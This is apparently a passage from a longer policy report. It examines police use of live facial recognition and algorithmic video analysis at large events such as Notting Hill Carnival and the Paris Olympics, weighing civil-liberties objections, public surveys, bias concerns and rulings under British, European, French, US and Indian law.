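The main objection to the cameras at Carnival concerns the people who set off no alert, so citing arrest figures doesn't answer it. These people accounted for more than 99.9% of the faces scanned in 2026. Big Brother Watch and Liberty in Britain and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) in the United States object mainly to facial recognition. In France, where the law on the Olympic trial ruled out face matching, the CNCDH and La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights association, also object to software that doesn't identify anyone. Amnesty International wants a ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance, and in 2021 it campaigned with India's Internet Freedom Foundation against police use of the technology in Hyderabad.

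### Checking everyone to find a few

In August 2025, eleven organisations asked Sir Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police commissioner, to keep facial recognition cameras away from Carnival. Their letter, which Big Brother Watch (2025) publicised, calls the technology "a mass surveillance tool that treats all Carnival-goers as potential suspects". The argument assumes that police need a reason specific to a person before checking their identity, and that comparing a face with a watchlist is an identity check. Big Brother Watch's *Londoners increasingly sceptical of facial recognition technology* (2026) makes the second assumption explicit, calling the scans "intrusive biometric identity checks" on millions of innocent people. In August 2026, the EFF, Liberty and six other groups wrote to Nottinghamshire Police to oppose a planned roll-out there (Collings, 2026, *EFF and Civil Society Groups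 Call on Nottinghamshire Police*).

Police reply that the software deletes every face that doesn't match the watchlist. British Transport Police said this about their station trial in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026). A passenger who isn't on the list leaves no entry in the system, and no officer learns their name.

The reply weakens the second premise. An officer who asks for someone's papers learns who that person is, while the software in a London van determines only that a passer-by doesn't resemble any of about 18,700 faces. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch told Jaffer that the technology turns people into "walking ID cards", but that description better fits Mobile Fortify, the app US immigration agents use to identify people from their faces.

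But deletion doesn't answer the first premise, because the software has already made the comparison by then. A guard who opens every visitor's bag has still searched the bags, even if he keeps no note of the contents. Deletion also protects only people who don't match, so it protects fewer people as the list grows. If police loaded every driving-licence photograph in the country, the same van would identify most of the adults who walked past, even under the same deletion rule. The reply therefore depends on the list being short, and police decide who goes on it.

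The CNCDH argues more broadly that people have historically been able to move about anonymously in public space, and that this makes private life and other freedoms possible there. It recommends banning real-time biometric identification in public, except against a serious and imminent threat to life, people's safety or vital installations. A defender of the cameras could answer that nobody has ever been fully anonymous in the street. An officer who has memorised twenty wanted faces looks out for them all day, and few people would call that a check on everyone the officer passes. The software differs in scale, having made roughly 5.5 billion comparisons between passing faces and faces on the list at the 2026 Carnival. The disagreement is about whether scale alone can make a harmless practice objectionable, which accuracy figures cannot settle.

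Surveys show that most people side with the police, with conditions. The Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) reports a survey of 3,920 people in England and Wales, carried out that January. Some 88% thought it at least sometimes acceptable to look for suspects with live facial recognition, but only 24% thought it always acceptable. Support also depended on the place:

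| Location | Share who would accept live facial recognition there |
|---|---|
| Airports | 81% |
| Large sporting events | 68% |
| Large performances | 66% |
| Protests | 64% |
| Festivals and carnivals | 55% |
| Around places of worship | 38% |

Chaggar told Jaffer that most people see the technology as Orwellian mass surveillance, but 70% of the Londoners in the poll that prompted her remark backed some police use. More than half wanted it only where there was a clear public benefit and strong safeguards. A company that sells facial verification commissioned the poll, but the Home Office got a similar result. Majority support doesn't determine whether the scans violate a right, since rights exist partly to protect minorities from majorities, but it weakens campaigners' claim to speak for the public.

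People can accept cameras and still prefer police officers. In a survey for the Comité d'évaluation, 38% of respondents named more police on the street as the top priority for public safety, and 18% chose cameras with AI. Londoners in the Police Foundation's *Focus groups on policing and technology* (2026) said officers on foot reassured them but were rare, and that the officers they did see were policing major events.

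### Analysis without names

La Quadrature du Net argues that software can conduct biometric surveillance without identifying anyone by name. It made this argument to members of parliament before they voted on the Olympics law, in Technopolice's *Projet de loi relatif aux Jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques de 2024* (2023). Whether the surveillance counts as biometric matters because EU law sets a much stricter test for police use of biometric data.

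The EU defines biometric data as data that comes from specific technical processing, relates to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and allows or confirms that person's unique identification. La Quadrature du Net argues that video analysis software meets all three conditions. It says that running an algorithm over video to extract information about someone is specific technical processing, and that a silhouette, a way of walking, a position on the ground or a direction of travel is a physical or behavioural characteristic. It argues that a system uniquely identifies someone if it can single them out from a group, even without a name. It cites the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of Europe's privacy regulators, which counts a system as biometric if it picks out visitors to a shopping centre by their physical features and follows them. The association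 adds that guards use an alert to find a particular person and often take their name, so the software makes identification possible even if it happens later.

In section 5.2.2 of its report, the Comité d'évaluation found that the detection software used no biometric data, nor even identifying details such as the colour of someone's clothes. It then asked whether spotting a silhouette amounts to the same thing, and whether operators may lawfully act on an alert and then look for the person on other cameras. It acknowledged that the point was disputed and answered yes for the time being. This is ambiguous because the "yes" follows two questions, but only "yes, it is lawful" fits the rest of the passage. The committee cites the Conseil d'État, which had advised that the software neither collects nor uses biometric data, and notes that the Senate agreed. It adds that the permitted uses excluded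 any data on gait, emotions or body temperature. This contradicts the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human-rights association, which had told the committee that the system could identify a person's gait.

This reasoning is thin, because the Conseil d'État and the Senate were commenting on a bill before anyone had installed the software, and the passage doesn't discuss the shopping-centre example. Even so, the committee's conclusion is more convincing than La Quadrature du Net's for the uses in the trial. The shopping-centre system recognises the same visitor again, whereas the software at Vaires raised the same alert for anyone who entered the zone and included nothing about the person's appearance. La Quadrature du Net has to count what the guards do afterwards as part of what the software does. On that view, an infrared burglar alarm that detects body heat and sends a guard to look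 for the intruder would come close to being biometric too. The association's argument is much stronger against software that follows a person from camera to camera by build and clothing, which the French trial didn't use.

Its practical worry doesn't depend on the label. The Comité d'évaluation accepts that after an alert, operators with enough cameras could follow the person by eye, especially on public transport. Without an alert, they could do this only if they happened to notice the person.

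The CNCDH sees little harm in software that detects a fire, but it objects to alerts for people who walk against the usual direction, because such alerts treat harmless but unusual behaviour as suspicious. It also points out that software companies largely define what counts as normal, since they usually choose the training images. Harmless behaviour triggered alerts in a London Underground test at Willesden Green station, which the Comité d'évaluation's report describes. For a year from October 2022, software there looked for aggression, among other things, and several times it raised an alert when a passenger had only lifted an arm.

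The CNCDH also fears that operators will follow the alerts without question, particularly as the software keeps a record of each one. The French trial showed little sign of this, as the Comité d'évaluation found that staff very rarely intervened solely because of the software. But many of the alerts were false, which leads operators to ignore them, and operators could follow a more accurate system more readily.

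### Whether people stay away

Some people may avoid a march, a religious festival or a carnival if they expect police to identify them there. The CNCDH raised this fear about drones over demonstrations, and it wants people to be able to protest anonymously. Someone who wrongly thinks a crowd-counting camera recognises faces has the same reason to stay at home as someone facing a real facial recognition van. In France, people who took part in focus groups often associated the Olympic trial with facial recognition, which it didn't use.

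Most of the research relies on asking people what they would do. The Mayor of London's *Ethics Panel sets out future framework for facial recognition software* (2019) and The Independent's *'Death knell' for facial recognition* both report an early survey by London's policing ethics panel, an independent body that advises City Hall. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) measured what people in China actually did.

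| Study | Sample | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics panel, 2019 | More than 1,000 Londoners | Young and ethnic-minority people more likely to stay away from events with live facial recognition; half of all respondents would feel safer | Stated intention and feeling |
| Home Office, January 2025 | 3,920 people in England and Wales | 67% would enter the area as before, 17% might avoid it or cut their time there, 4% would avoid it, 8% would be more willing to enter | Stated intention |
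| Comité d'évaluation, December 2024 | 1,005 people in France | A large majority would feel at ease and free around cameras with AI | Stated feeling |
| Beraja and colleagues | Records of unrest and police purchases in China | Less unrest than expected where police had bought more facial recognition | Behaviour |

The Home Office's averages hide differences between groups. People from ethnic minorities were more likely to say they would avoid the area or consider avoiding it. Men, people under 35, gay, lesbian and bisexual people and graduates were more likely to say they would consider avoiding it or cutting their time there. An event that draws mainly on these groups, such as Carnival, a Pride parade or a student protest, could lose more people than the 4% suggests. But it is easier to tell a survey that you would avoid a place than to give up a day out with friends. The question was also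 about "a particular public area", and people might answer differently about a protest against the police.

Attendance figures are too rough to test these answers. Police expected more than a million people at Carnival in 2025, and a press estimate for 2026 was around two million. If 4% of a million people stayed at home, attendance would fall by 40,000, which is too small a drop to detect in these estimates.

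The Comité d'évaluation found no evidence that the trial had deterred people from coming or encouraged them to come, and it took some reassurance from its survey. But only one respondent in five claimed to know precisely what the trial was, and people can't avoid cameras they don't know about. The finding shows that a little-known experiment kept few people away. It is much weaker evidence of how people would respond to a van with a large sign on its side.

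Chinese police buy more facial recognition after unrest, so a simple comparison would make the technology look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues instead studied weather conditions that make unrest more likely. These conditions led to less unrest in places where police had already built up more of the technology. Purchases of AI by other parts of government had no such effect, which suggests that police use made the difference.

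This is the best evidence that facial recognition can reduce protest, but it doesn't show how. People may have stayed at home out of fear, or police may have found the organisers first. A protester in China also risks far more than one in London or Paris, so the size of the effect can't be applied to those cities. Beraja and colleagues caution against concluding that AI is the main source of China's political stability.

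Interviews with protesters have a different gap, because they leave out anyone whom surveillance has frightened away altogether. *Information Security in Small-Scale Protests* (2026), a study of Ugandan opponents of an oil pipeline, is based on interviews with 13 people, 11 of whom had been arrested or detained after protesting. Such interviews can show the ways committed protesters cope with surveillance.

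### Why Carnival

According to BBC News' *Met defends facial recognition plan for Carnival*, the letter to Rowley also complains that the force chose to use a technology with a history of inaccuracy and racial bias at an event that "specifically celebrates the British African Caribbean community". Rebecca Vincent, then interim director of Big Brother Watch, called the choice "particularly sinister" in a Big Brother Watch (2025) statement. The complaint combines a claim about the software's errors with a claim about where police use it, and the two need different evidence.

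On errors, Rowley replied that the force had chosen its algorithm with care and that the algorithm "does not perform in a way which exhibits bias". That claim is too confident, given the racial imbalance in London's false alerts. But the cameras produced only three confirmed false alerts in total at the 2025 and 2026 Carnivals, so errors harmed very few people there. Public distrust is much more widespread than these errors. In an ICO survey, 49% of respondents believed that facial recognition may work less well for some groups.

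The claim about the choice of event would still apply even if the software never made a mistake. If police scan one community's festival but not others, its members will make up more of the people checked and arrested. Rowley responded by pointing to crime. He said police had made almost 350 arrests at the 2024 Carnival, for offences including homicide, rape and possession of weapons, and that a small minority used the event to commit serious crimes. "Why wouldn't we use it in this context?" he asked.

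That question applies to any crowd large enough to contain wanted people, so it can't explain the choice of Carnival. The arrest figure would help if the force compared it with other events. If a million people came, 350 arrests is about one for every 2,900 people. A football final or a rock festival might have a higher or lower rate.

The force's later operations weaken the charge that it singled out Carnival. In 2026 it also used the cameras at three football matches and at the "Unite the Kingdom" march. The three home grounds hold roughly 145,000 people in total, and at the matches the cameras counted about 51,000 faces, or one for every three seats. At Carnival they counted one face for every three to seven visitors, depending on whether one or two million came. These ratios are crude because the cameras also count passers-by, but they don't suggest that police scanned Carnival-goers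 more heavily than football supporters.

The pattern across London is harder to dismiss, since almost half of the 2025 operations took place in wards with above-average Black populations. Garbett argues that some Londoners are overpoliced and underprotected. Police can answer that they go where crime is, and the public broadly agrees. In the Home Office survey, 79% thought live facial recognition always or usually acceptable in high-crime areas, compared with 36% in low-crime areas. But crime records depend partly on where police look. A fairer test would be whether, among areas with similar rates of victim-reported crime, police still use the cameras more often in those with more Black residents.

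The Comité d'évaluation examined the choice of sites in France. It described how an operator could discriminate without any fault in the software, for example by drawing the detection zone over only one stand of a stadium to watch a younger or poorer crowd. It also noted that the metro stations Bir-Hakeim and Porte d'Aubervilliers have different passengers. It found that each station on the trial's map was near a venue or was a busy interchange, and it identified no discriminatory use.

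The committee found that the software could mistake people sitting beside their luggage in railway stations for abandoned objects. It warned that this could direct attention to homeless people if someone misused the system. The CNCDH thinks such biases are almost impossible to find by inspecting the software itself, but can be found by looking at whom the alerts affect.

### Notice and consent

People can take another route or complain only if they know the cameras are there. In France, the Paris police put up 40 A3 posters, and the SNCF put up 150 A3 or A4 posters at station entrances and exits and on platforms. Cannes installed panels like motorway signs, with the dates of each operation. Websites gave further details.

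Members of the Comité d'évaluation repeatedly saw that passers-by missed the posters about the trial, especially the A4 ones, and that even people who knew about the trial overlooked them. The committee also found the official phrase, "augmented video protection", too obscure. During the Olympics, 32 people looked at the SNCF's web page about the trial, and nobody asked the company for access to their data. Students from Sciences Po, a Paris university, interviewed 40 rail passengers in a project with the CNIL and concluded that the notices didn't work. The passengers struggled to tell the software apart from facial recognition and knew little about their rights.

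The low number of requests therefore can't count as consent. The committee suggested that people either hadn't seen the posters or didn't feel concerned, and the interviews support the first explanation. Official notice could also come too late for anyone to challenge an authorisation in court before the software went live. The Paris police chief signed the authorisation for the start of the Games on 25 July 2024, the day before the opening ceremony, but the police published it five days later.

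There is less evidence about the signs on British vans. In the Home Office survey, 11% of people who knew that police use facial recognition had seen or heard of it in their own area. Of those 422 people, 49% had learned of it from social media and 29% from police vans. These figures don't show how many people notice a sign as they walk past it. Researchers could find out cheaply by stopping people just beyond a van and asking whether they noticed the sign.

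A sign gives notice but not consent, even if everyone reads it, because consent requires a way to refuse. The French decree excluded the right to object to the software. In London, people can turn back. During the early trials, the ethics panel recommended that the force tell people it wouldn't treat declining a scan as grounds for suspicion, according to the Mayor of London. Turning back is practical when there are four camera sites around a carnival, but it will be much less practical if the Metropolitan Police carries out its plan to fix dozens of cameras to street furniture in central London by the end of 2026. Those cameras would scan hundreds of thousands of faces a day, according to *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition* (Foot, 2026). Liberty's director, Akiko Hart, told Foot that the force should pause until there is a law.

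Police can fairly reply that individual consent would defeat the purpose, since wanted people would refuse. If so, the public has to consent collectively, through its representatives. In a letter that the London Assembly published, City Hall, which oversees the force, says it is satisfied with the force's documentation, internal governance and controls. The letter covers how well the force follows its own rules, but not whether Londoners agreed to them. In the poll that Jaffer reports, 72% wanted a say in how facial recognition is used. Even the technology's supporters in the London Assembly have put forward a motion under which the mayor would gauge the boroughs' support. Asking the boroughs would reach people who live near the cameras, but most of the crowd at an event the size of Carnival comes from elsewhere.

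## When do courts and laws allow it?

City Hall can check whether the Metropolitan Police follows its own rules, but judges decide whether those rules are lawful. Judges in Europe mostly apply the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds 46 countries, including the United Kingdom. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg makes the final decision on how to interpret it. Article 8 protects private life, Article 10 free expression and Article 11 peaceful assembly. Police may limit all three rights, but only if they meet certain conditions, which judges check in a set order.

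### The human-rights test

Judges first ask whether police have interfered with a person's right to private life under Article 8. Photographing someone in a public street normally isn't an interference. Live facial recognition is, because the software extracts data that identifies the person and compares it with a list. English judges take this view even though the software discards almost everyone's data within moments, according to the High Court's *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026). They take the deletion into account later, when they consider how serious the interference is.

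The interference must also be "in accordance with the law". Police need a legal power and published rules, and people must be able to foresee roughly how police will use the power. British police have used live facial recognition without a specific statute, relying on their common-law duty to prevent and detect crime. Courts accept this basis for methods that involve no physical intrusion, but taking fingerprints or a DNA swab requires a statute.

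Most disputes are therefore about foreseeability. A rule fails if its scope is "in practice dependent on the will of those who apply it", as the former Supreme Court judge Lord Sumption put it. More intrusive measures need more precise rules. In *Gillan v United Kingdom* (2010), the Strasbourg court found a breach because a terrorism law let British officers stop and search people on a hunch. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court upheld a power to stop and search people for knives because officers had to have evidence, define the area, limit the period and record their reasons.

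Police then need a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime or protecting public safety. At a carnival they almost always have one.

Finally, the interference must be "necessary in a democratic society". For the European Court of Human Rights, this means it must answer a "pressing social need" and be proportionate. British judges divide proportionality into four parts, which the Supreme Court set out in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013). The aim must be important enough to justify limiting a right, and the measure must have a rational connection to it. There must be no less intrusive measure that would serve the aim about as well. And the benefits must outweigh the harm to the people affected.

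### The test applied to an invented carnival

Suppose police park two camera vans on the approaches to a two-day carnival. The cameras scan 80,000 faces against a list of 4,000 people who have skipped court or are suspected of violent crime. Police have intelligence that two gangs plan to fight there. They have published their rules and put up signs, and the software deletes every face that doesn't match.

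Police have interfered with the private lives of all 80,000 people, but their rules are public and their aim is legitimate. The intelligence links the use of cameras to that aim. Officers couldn't memorise 4,000 faces, and knife arches would find weapons but not wanted people.

A court would also weigh the intrusion, which is a momentary scan for most people and a wrongful stop for a few. The High Court recorded the laboratory's false-alert rates for the Metropolitan Police's software at a threshold of 0.6. There was one false alert per 60,000 faces with 1,000 people on the list, and one per 6,000 with 10,000. At those rates the invented carnival would produce about five false alerts, and an English court would probably uphold the operation.

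Changing one fact at a time shows what that answer depends on.

| Changed fact | Part of the test it affects | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The cameras only count people | Interference | Little or no interference beyond that of ordinary CCTV |
| The rules let officers add anyone "of interest" to the list | In accordance with the law | Unlawful, however well the day goes |
| Police want a record of who marches with a political group | Aim and necessity | Almost certainly unlawful |
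| There is no intelligence, and earlier scans there found nobody | Rational connection | Doubtful |
| The list grows to 18,000, mostly people with unpaid fines | Fair balance | Much weaker, with about 24 false alerts and less to gain |
| The system keeps every face for a month | Fair balance, and probably the law as well | Probably unlawful |

### Bridges

South Wales Police, whose cameras raised the 2,297 false alerts at the Cardiff final, had to defend the same pilot project in court. They used the cameras about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019 and may have scanned 500,000 faces, according to the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales Press Summary* (2020). Their watchlists held between 400 and 800 people. Edward Bridges, a civil-liberties campaigner who wasn't on a watchlist, was near the cameras in a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition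 in March 2018.

In August 2020 the Court of Appeal upheld three of Bridges's five grounds in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales*. The most important concerned the force's rules. The judges placed facial recognition between police photographs and the retention of DNA, noting that the technology was new, that it processed sensitive data automatically, and that nearly everyone it scanned was of no interest to police. The rules had to make clear who could go on a watchlist and where police could set up the cameras. But the force's lists could include people "of possible interest" for intelligence, and no document gave criteria for choosing locations.

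The judges didn't write new rules for the force. They suggested that deciding whom to look for might also determine where police looked, since police would go where they had reason to expect those people. They also called immediate deletion of non-matches crucial and wanted the rules to require it.

Bridges also won on two points about how the force had prepared. It had wrongly assumed in its data-protection impact assessment that the cameras didn't infringe Article 8. It had also breached its equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider whether a policy could discriminate, because it hadn't taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased. The judges saw no clear evidence of bias, but a force can breach the duty by failing to check, even if its software is unbiased.

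But Bridges lost on proportionality. The judges weighed the actual and expected benefits of the cameras against their effect on him, which they considered negligible. They held that this effect did not carry more weight just because many other people had also experienced it.

This is central to the civil-liberties objection, because if judges never add up small intrusions, scanning four million people is no harder to justify than scanning one. The comparison also looks lopsided, because it weighs the benefits to the whole public against the harm to one man. In the judges' defence, adding up trivial harms could lead courts to rule against ordinary CCTV and speed cameras too. But the Metropolitan Police's own policy, written four years later, takes the opposite view and requires officers to treat an operation as less likely to be proportionate the more people it affects.

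### Glukhin

*Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), a European Court of Human Rights case, concerned Nikolay Glukhin, who rode the Moscow metro in August 2019 with a life-size cardboard figure of an arrested activist holding a protest banner. Police identified him from pictures on Telegram and arrested him at a metro station a week after the protest. He said officers told him that facial recognition cameras had picked him out. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles (about €283) for not giving notice of a solo demonstration that used a "quickly (de)assembled object".

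The Strasbourg judges found that Russia had violated both his privacy and his freedom of expression. They held that facial recognition requires detailed rules and strong safeguards against abuse, especially when it is used live. According to The Data Brief, a legal publication, Russia did not point to any procedures for authorising searches, storing data or supervising police. It also reports that the judges demanded "the highest level of justification" because the data came from a political protest. Police had no pressing need to use such a tool against a peaceful man for a minor offence.

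The ruling leaves police some room to use facial recognition near marches. London's police scanned people near the "Unite the Kingdom" march for faces already on a list, and if they wanted someone for a stabbing, being at a protest would do little to protect him. *Glukhin* would apply much more directly if police listed people for organising an unauthorised march, or searched footage afterwards to fine those who attended. The judgment also includes the UN human rights commissioner's recommendation to use existing recordings only to identify suspects in serious crimes.

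### Thompson and Carlo

On 23 February 2024, the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition software flagged Shaun Thompson near London Bridge, wrongly matching him to his brother, who was on the police's list. Thompson was a 39-year-old Black volunteer with a group that works to keep young people out of violence. A court had issued a warrant for his brother, who had allegedly broken his bail after being accused of seriously injuring Thompson.

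Officers doubted they had the right man, but they still questioned him and made him prove his identity. When he refused to give fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. He showed them a passport photograph on his phone, and they let the matter drop after checking his brother's police record. The stop lasted over 20 minutes and officers also looked for scars and tattoos, according to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight*. The force has since raised its threshold from 0.6 to 0.64, but this may not prevent mistakes between brothers who look very alike.

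Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, sued the force. It replaced its policy in September 2024, and the two sides settled the claims about the old one, with Thompson receiving a payment. The judges therefore never decided whether his stop was lawful. The force had decided to review the policy in March 2024, two months before the claim, although Big Brother Watch credits the lawsuit with prompting the review. Under the new policy, police can still add a victim of serious crime to a watchlist if specific intelligence places that person near the cameras, but the group says the policy removed "victims" from the watchlists.

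On 21 April 2026, the High Court rejected the remaining claim, that the new policy still gave officers too much freedom over where to use the cameras. Under the policy, police may use live facial recognition only in crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect major events and critical infrastructure, or where intelligence indicates a particular person is. Each use has its own rules on the watchlist and the location, and a senior officer must refuse any operation that isn't proportionate. The judges considered this very different from *Gillan*, where individual officers could act on hunches.

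Most of the argument was about crime hotspots. The force divides London into hexagons 400 metres across and counts a hexagon as a hotspot if it is in the worst quarter of its police area, either for crime rate or for how fast crime is rising. Martin Utley, a mathematician who gave evidence for the claimants, estimated that hotspots and their approaches covered 85% of London, or 62% if he counted only roads and paths. The force said the parts of hotspots where it could physically place cameras made up 7.6%. The judges excluded Utley's reports, reasoning that the size of the area a rule covers does not determine how clear the rule is. That is right about foreseeability, but it leaves open whether scanning so much of a city is justified.

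A longer watchlist produces more false alerts, as the rates in the judgment show. This casts doubt on the judges' argument that adding people with no link to the area makes a list no more intrusive for innocent passers-by. At the force's low error rate in 2026, the extra harm is small but not zero.

For a large event, the policy requires that the public be likely to attend and that police have intelligence of a likely threat to public safety. Police will usually have such intelligence for a carnival of a million people, so the second condition probably excludes few big events. The cameras must be within about 300 metres of the event or as close as practicable to its transport links. The list may include suspects in serious crimes, people wanted by the courts, and offenders under supervision, which is why officers could stop registered sex offenders at Carnival.

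The list for events doesn't mention missing people, although the force said it was looking for them at the 2025 Carnival. The policy allows police to add a missing person only when specific intelligence suggests that the person will be nearby, so adding every missing Londoner would have broken it.

The claimants' barrister accepted that police might be justified in using the cameras at places such as football stadiums, and he didn't criticise the rule on events. He also didn't argue that the cameras were disproportionate or that the force had breached its equality duty. The judges called his argument about race "thin". They declined to consider permanent cameras like those in Croydon because they regarded this as speculation about the future.

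The High Court judges also left open whether the force reuses its watchlists. They said it was hard to explain two lists of exactly the same size as coincidence, but that this concerned how police applied the policy, not what it allowed. Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues point out in *Just saying…5 things the High Court in the Thompson case* that police routinely delete the lists, so nobody outside the police can check how officers compiled them.

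A later claimant could use some of the evidence from this case. A statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which intervened in the case, examined 130 operations from September 2024 to May 2025. The average list held 15,537 people, and an operation identified an average of 0.06% of them, or about nine. A court assessing proportionality would have to consider why the other 15,500 or so were listed.

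Thompson said he intended to appeal, according to the legal blog Inforrm, and Big Brother Watch began raising money for the appeal. The ruling stands unless a higher court overturns it. Parliament may change the rules first, since the government plans a statute on police facial recognition.

### The EU's ban and its exceptions

English judges allow facial recognition if police write good rules for it, whereas EU law starts with a ban. Article 5 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places, and the ban took effect on 2 February 2025. It covers software that identifies people without their active involvement, typically from a distance, by comparing them with a reference database. This includes a camera van with a watchlist and, most likely, smart glasses that scan passers-by.

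There are three exceptions, and police may use them only where strictly necessary:

- to search for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- to find suspects in listed serious crimes, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

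A country must pass its own law before its police can use any of these exceptions. Police then need approval for each use from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they may start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours, but if they are refused, they must stop and delete the results. They must also assess the effect on fundamental rights.

The Metropolitan Police's Carnival operation would fail this test, although the Act doesn't bind British police. The Act allows police to look for specifically targeted people, and the force's list held more than 18,000. Someone who missed a court date for shoplifting isn't a suspect in a crime listed in the Act, and neither is a registered sex offender whom officers only want to check. A French or German force with good intelligence about an armed gang could get permission, but for a much shorter list.

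Crowd counting and alerts about intruders or abandoned bags fall outside the ban because the software identifies nobody and has no database of people to compare them with. A ticket gate that checks spectators against their own photographs is also exempt, since the spectator takes part and the software only confirms a claimed identity. It is less clear whether the ban covers software that follows an unnamed person from camera to camera by clothing and build. La Quadrature du Net's argument that singling someone out amounts to identification would matter much more there than it did for the French trial. Data-protection law applies to all these systems if people are recognisable in the video.

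Searching recorded footage for a face is legal under the Act but counts as "high-risk". Police will need approval from a judicial or administrative authority, within 48 hours at the latest, except when first identifying a suspect from facts directly linked to a crime. They may not run untargeted searches. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU's 2026 amendments, part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The amendments didn't postpone the ban on real-time identification.

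The delay matters for events because police can often choose between scanning a crowd live and searching the video afterwards. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people who attend banned assemblies, a change aimed at Budapest Pride. Attending a banned assembly is a minor offence, far less serious than those on the Act's list, so scanning the parade live would break the Act's ban on live facial recognition. Searching photographs of the parade the next day falls under the high-risk rules, which don't yet apply. However, *Glukhin* already applies and points strongly against such searches.

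### The French Constitutional Council

France's constitution also protects private life, and the Constitutional Council can review a law before it takes effect. In decision 2023-850 DC of 17 May 2023, the Council examined the Olympics law that authorised algorithmic video surveillance. It accepted that automated analysis can extract far more information, and more precise information, from the same cameras, so Parliament had to provide specific safeguards.

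The Council found the law's safeguards sufficient. The law covered only events at particular risk, so the threat of theft or vandalism wasn't enough. A prefect had to give reasons for each authorisation and limit its length. The law also forbade face matching and left decisions to people. It allowed a prefect to withdraw an authorisation once the risk had passed, but the Council added that the prefect must do so immediately.

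The safeguards fix where and when police may use the software, and much the same points decided the British cases. The British question of who is on the list doesn't arise, because the French system has no list of people. The French parliament wrote its limits into law, whereas a London police commissioner can rewrite the force's policy.

In April 2025 the Council struck down a first attempt to extend the trial because Parliament had added it to a transport-security bill that was too loosely related. The decision didn't address privacy. The Council also reviewed the 2026 law that extends the trial, in decision 2026-915 DC. The 2023 safeguards apply mainly to each event, so a longer trial can respect them as long as prefects don't treat ordinary weekend matches as exceptional.

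### The United States

No general federal statute governs police facial recognition in the United States. The main constitutional limit is the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Supreme Court said that the amendment doesn't protect what people knowingly expose to the public. A face at a parade seems to fit that description, so a court would probably not treat a single scan as a search. American law has no equivalent of the European starting point that extracting biometric data is in itself an interference.

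Police may need a warrant to track someone over time. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's phone location records, because the records reveal so much about the person's life. In 2021 a federal appeals court applied this reasoning to a Baltimore program in which aircraft photographed most of the city and police could use the images to reconstruct people's movements. By the same reasoning, police probably don't need a warrant for a camera at one gate, but they might need one to link a whole city's cameras and trace a spectator for days.

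States and cities fill some of the gaps, so the rules can change from one venue to the next. Washington State requires a warrant for real-time identification, except in emergencies or, with a court order, to find a missing person. In 2020, Boston banned its agencies from using facial recognition, but the ban did not cover the 2026 World Cup matches advertised as Boston's, which took place in Foxborough, a separate town about 30 miles away. Illinois has a strict biometric privacy law that applies to private companies but not the police, so a stadium owner there may need a spectator's consent for a face scan that a police officer could do without it.

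### India

India's Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right in *Puttaswamy v Union of India* (2017). Under a test similar to the European one, the state needs a law, a legitimate aim and proportionate means to restrict that right. One of the judges added that there must be safeguards against abuse.

Delhi's use of glasses and camera vans is hardest to justify at the first step of that test, because no Indian statute specifically authorises police to scan a crowd. A 2022 law lets police take photographs, fingerprints and iris scans from convicts and people they have arrested. That can help explain where a database comes from, but the law doesn't cover searching the database for everyone at a protest. Police can point to their general duty to prevent crime, as British forces do. The Supreme Court could accept that argument in Rahim's case and still ask, as the judges did in *Bridges*,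 what limits whom police look for and where.

The 2023 data-protection act gives protesters little help. Most of its duties don't apply when data is used to prevent or investigate crime, including the duties to obtain consent and to let people see their data. The central government can also exempt whole agencies on grounds such as security and public order. Most of the remaining duties don't start until May 2027.

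The court will therefore have to rely mainly on *Puttaswamy*. If it reaches the question of proportionality, the results from Jantar Mantar will count against the police, because prison records contradict some of the software's matches there.

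## Do powers granted for an event outlast it?

Courts judge a surveillance system as it stands when someone challenges it, and systems change afterwards. When the French Constitutional Council approved the Olympic software in 2023, the trial was due to end on 31 March 2025, but it can now run until the end of 2030. The High Court declined to consider permanent cameras when it upheld the Metropolitan Police's policy in April 2026, and by September the force was preparing to install them in the West End.

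### Four kinds of expansion

A system can run for longer, cover more places, serve a new purpose or gain a new function. Running crowd-counting software for three more years changes little for someone who goes to one match a year. Using it to look for shoplifters changes the kind of behaviour that triggers an alert, even if the cameras stay where they are. Adding face matching would change what police can learn about everyone on camera.

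Function creep is use beyond what the authorities approved. If transport staff had used the Olympic software on street sellers without permission, that would have been function creep. If parliament votes in public to allow the same use, it is a new policy. People may object to it just as strongly, but they can argue against it before it takes effect and vote against its supporters later.

French law is fairly clear on this point. Police may use such software on the street only if a specific law authorises it and sets its limits, according to CNIL guidance (2024). Britain has no equivalent rule for live facial recognition, and the position there is less clear.

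| Kind of expansion | Example | Who decided | Function creep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer duration | French trial extended from March 2025 to December 2030 | Parliament | No |
| More places | French software at buildings exposed to terrorism | Parliament, but the interior minister picks the buildings | No, though nobody votes on each building |
| More places | Fixed cameras in Croydon, then the West End | Metropolitan Police | Unclear, because the force sets its own limits |
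| New purpose | Detecting theft in French shops | Parliament dropped the proposal | No |
| New function | Face search in Briefcam, in one French investigation | Police | Yes |

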